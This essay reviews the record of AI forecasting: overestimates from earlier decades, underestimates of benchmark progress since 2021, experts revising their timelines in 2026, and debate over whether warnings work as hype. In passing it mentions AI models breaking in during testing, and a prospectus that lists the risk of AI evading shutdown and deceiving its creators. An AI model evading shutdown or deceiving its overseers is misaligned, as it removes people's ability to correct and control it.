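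Hendler gives two other causes. AI researchers stopped treating expert systems as part of their field, although these programs were succeeding in industry, and cheap computers disrupted how research was organised. So broken promises probably cost the field money, but nobody can say how much.

These mistaken predictions did much less harm to the people who made them. Simon went on to win the Turing Award and a Nobel prize in economics. Hinton, who puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in a call for action on AI in November 2026, even though Hinton had been wrong about radiologists.

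Altman had compared GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD, but many users were disappointed when OpenAI released it in August 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's main adviser on AI, then declared that the doomsayers' predictions had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI (Garrison Lovely, *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, an MIT Technology Review article published in translation by the Slovenian magazine Monitor).

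Missed expectations gave opponents an argument. But Sacks and Krishnan were already in the camp that worried about too much regulation, so their response isn't evidence that anyone changed sides. The argument was also somewhat unfair to the people issuing warnings, since the boast about PhDs was Altman's. The effect didn't last long. About a year later, members of Congress were proposing a mandatory "kill switch" for AI systems, and Sanders wanted to halt AI development altogether.

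Marcus worries about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation", in which people ignore the warnings when true AGI does arrive. That could happen, especially with titles like *AI 2027* or essays like Shumer's, but the recent experiments on AI messages didn't test whether readers who learn about one missed date are less likely to believe the next one. False alarms plausibly reduce credibility, and there is some evidence that they do so among people who fund research, but no one has shown this for the public.

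### From 6.9% to 50.3%

Records of how people forecast AI have improved since 2021. That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One question was about MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model had scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3% (Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*).

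That result came out on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast that proved far too low would have been slightly too high a day earlier. Better evidence that progress was surprising came from a separate forecast for 2026, for which Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500. It gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, and models reached that score four years early.

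The forecasters underestimated progress on other questions, but they somewhat overestimated it on recognising images that someone has subtly altered to fool the model.

Forecasters also got better with practice, though not equally. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that a year later the record on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's own forecast. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasts were again far too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. In a separate tournament, superforecasters had initially given a 95% chance that the MATH record would still be below 55% in 2024.

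Some people forecast slow progress, and others said progress was ending. Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* came out in March 2022, less than four months before the record on MATH jumped. He was mainly concerned with reliability and reasoning, and models are still unreliable in many ways. But a reader who remembered only the title would not have expected the progress of the next four years. People talked about a wall again after GPT-5. The best score on FrontierMath then rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, according to Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

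Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. Todd suggests that anyone who heard a company leader say "six months" and expected six to 18 months would have done quite well.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, but AI did it in September 2026. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted something like this in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

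The survey that Epoch AI analysed had better results, at least on benchmarks. Most of its respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Steinhardt's contest) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
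| Programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks in Cybench, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents' largest underestimate was about money, and they greatly overestimated how much the public would care.

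### Changing one's mind in November

In November 2026, several well-known people moved up their predictions for when advanced AI will arrive. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

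Patel's main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 people complained that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that AI research suits these abilities even better, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company only needs a training method that works.

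Changes of mind like these are a different kind of evidence from Steinhardt's contest, though they are often cited as proof that people underestimated AI. The contest's forecasts could be checked against models' actual scores on MATH, but nobody knows yet whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030, so Patel's old forecast could still turn out better than his new one. The same is true of Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast, which centred on the 2050s for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls it twenty years too late, but only by comparison with what forecasters now expect.

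Some informed people still expect a longer wait. Ege Erdil, a researcher who appeared in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), gives about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion. His median date for full automation is 2040.

It is harder to show what harm has come from underestimating the speed of progress. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that abilities often emerge faster than experts expect, which leaves safety measures behind. The break-ins during testing fit this pattern. But Grey and Segerie also reproduce a safety index from the summer of 2025 in which no company scored above a D for its plans to manage existential risk, though the companies said they would build AGI within the decade. These companies expected the fastest progress and were still unprepared, so underestimating speed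 can't be the only reason that safety measures lag. Competition between companies is probably another.

### Which mistake is more common?

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the famous mistakes were mostly overestimates. Vernor Vinge's thirty-year deadline, set in 1993, also passed unmet in 2023. But nobody held regular forecasting contests in those decades. Simon's prediction is famous because it was bold and wrong, while a cautious colleague who expected too little would have said nothing worth quoting. The early record therefore shows that prominent people overestimated AI, but not that most people did.

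Since about 2021, most groups of forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. This conclusion is much firmer, because the forecasters wrote down numbers in advance. But it applies mainly to tests, which AI companies work hard to do well on. Forecasts about other aspects of AI have been more mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so their errors balanced out overall. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on the economy or employment by now.

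People also still overestimate AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, later revised to about 75%. People who read METR's graph as showing how long an AI can work alone overestimate what AI can do now.

The recent run of underestimates also doesn't mean that the next forecasts will be too low. Forecasters learn, and those who have just been embarrassed may overcorrect. *Quickly, There’s No Time* argues that many people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, but it also raises the concern that some people are now overreacting.

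The power claim has no comparable record. A forecaster can't score a prediction about what a superintelligence could do until one exists, and the ship and the "autocomplete" essay are single examples.

### Who gains from a frightening story?

AI companies gain when people think that AI is powerful. Customers buy more of it, investors pay more for shares, and governments that see AI as strategically vital give them contracts. A warning that AI might end the world can have the same effect as an advertisement, because it implies that the technology is powerful. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype", since the critics accept an industry's boasts and add only that they are alarming. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also think that AI's boosters and doomsayers exaggerate what the technology can do.

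This complaint also has a long history. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) quotes the historian David Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", or worries about problems that it would almost be nice to have. Klippenstein (2026) begins *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* by saying that everyone in the debate is trying to sell you something, just below an appeal for paid subscriptions. He writes that there is profit in the attention, and that American spy agencies think AI merely magnifies existing threats.

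There is some evidence against the idea that fear is good for business. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, so he would benefit if warnings helped sales. But he complained that an "end-of-the-world narrative" had done a lot of damage and was scaring people away from investing, the Deccan Herald reported. The damage can't have been very great, since Nvidia was then worth $4.5 trillion. Still, Futurism describes several AI executives as baffled by how much the public dislikes AI, and attributes some of that dislike to their own talk of extinction, so warnings may repel customers even if they impress investors.

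Some people with nothing to sell give the same warnings, which is the best test of whether the warnings are marketing. Hinton left Google in 2023. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. That same month, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a survey of current and former government officials. Dozens of them put the chance that AI would escape human control at 10% or more, and nearly half the respondents were current or former members of the US Defense Department. Officials don't sell AI products, but those who were worried may have been more likely to respond.

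Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he isn't an outsider. But in his lectures, in which he spoke only for himself, he said that developers should probably slow down now, which someone trying to sell AI would be unlikely to recommend.

Commercial interest therefore can't explain all of the warnings. The warnings could still be wrong, and they aren't fully independent of one another. Mother Jones calls the people who fear extinction "a small world" and points out that two of the three it quotes, Christiano and Cotra, are married. Cotra works for METR, which needs the AI companies' permission to study them from the inside, and that could make even an honest group reluctant to offend them.

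Doubts about the dangers of AI can also serve a company's interests. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that control of AI by a few companies is the bigger danger. Meta used to give its models away, so strict rules on releasing them would have hurt it. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions sceptics who say that doomsday talk could lead to rules that favour large companies over small ones. This could happen even if every warning is sincere, because large companies can more easily afford to comply.

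The same statement can support opposite suspicions. Anthropic's share prospectus lists the risk that AI could evade shutdown orders and deceive its creators. *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button*, published in Common Dreams, asks whether the companies' earlier warnings were part of a public relations plan. Companies normally list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one, so the passage is weak evidence either way about Anthropic's sincerity.

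### Did the warnings speed up AI?

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent much of his career arguing that AGI could kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman saw first-hand why OpenAI began, and the mechanism is believable. If you tell ambitious people that a machine would be the most powerful thing ever built, some will want to build it, and a few will think they can do it more safely than anybody else. But Altman also had a reason to tease a critic. He can't know what would have happened without Yudkowsky, and neural networks were already improving quickly when OpenAI began in 2015.

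Marcus also accuses people who said AGI was near, more broadly, of giving AI companies free publicity, making them rich, and convincing the US government that it had to have the technology. His example is the quarrel in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's AI for mass surveillance or for drones without human control, and OpenAI signed a contract instead. Marcus suggests that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". But Hegseth could also have learned about AI's military value from his own staff or from the companies' salespeople.

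AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that the people most vocal about existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It cites an interview with Hinton about his fear of the technology he helped to build. Hinton certainly sped up AI, but through decades of research, long before he warned anybody, which is a different accusation from saying that the warnings sped it up.

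The accusation is probably most accurate for the early years, when few investors had heard of AGI and one persuasive writer could affect whether a laboratory got money. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, by Todd's figures, and no longer needed a writer to explain why their product mattered. Governments may still be easier to influence, because a politician who hears that AI is immensely powerful could conclude that the country should restrict it or build it first. The bills in Congress and the race with China suggest that politicians are drawing both conclusions, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

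### What each mistake costs

Underestimating speed may do more harm than overestimating it, depending on how bad it would be to be unprepared. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to prepare for extremely capable AI, and would otherwise lose $10 billion if such AI arrived before 2029. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 10%. Erdil's estimate of 20% is high enough, and so is Daniel Kokotajlo's of more than 50%. If the loss were only $3 billion, the chance would have to be above about 33%, and the two would disagree about what to do. Different estimates can therefore justify the same decision when the potential loss is large enough, which may be why Patel found that the two agreed on much more than he had expected, including that the world needed a plan.

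If very capable AI arrives sooner than forecast, the harm from that mistake depends on whether the AI is dangerous, or upends people's jobs before they can adjust. These questions are separate from how fast AI is improving, and someone who expects neither outcome can reasonably think the mistake would do little harm. When writers weigh a loss by its probability, they can also make the loss so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any precaution. But some precautions do harm too. A long pause in AI research, for example, would delay any new drug that AI would have helped to develop.

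*Quickly, There's No Time* recommends plans that don't depend on either date. A good plan would work if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and have a fallback if it didn't. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious incidents would be useful in both cases, but spending all your savings would not.

These errors also harm different people. Overstating AI's power can endanger people who never read the claim, such as the crew of a ship that a chatbot has misidentified, while understating it can endanger companies whose networks a model breaks into. Forecasts that place advances too late are probably hardest on people outside the industry, since staff at AI companies can see what is coming months before the public can. Forecasts that place them too early do the most harm to people who make large decisions based on them. A medical student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have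 given up a career that still exists.
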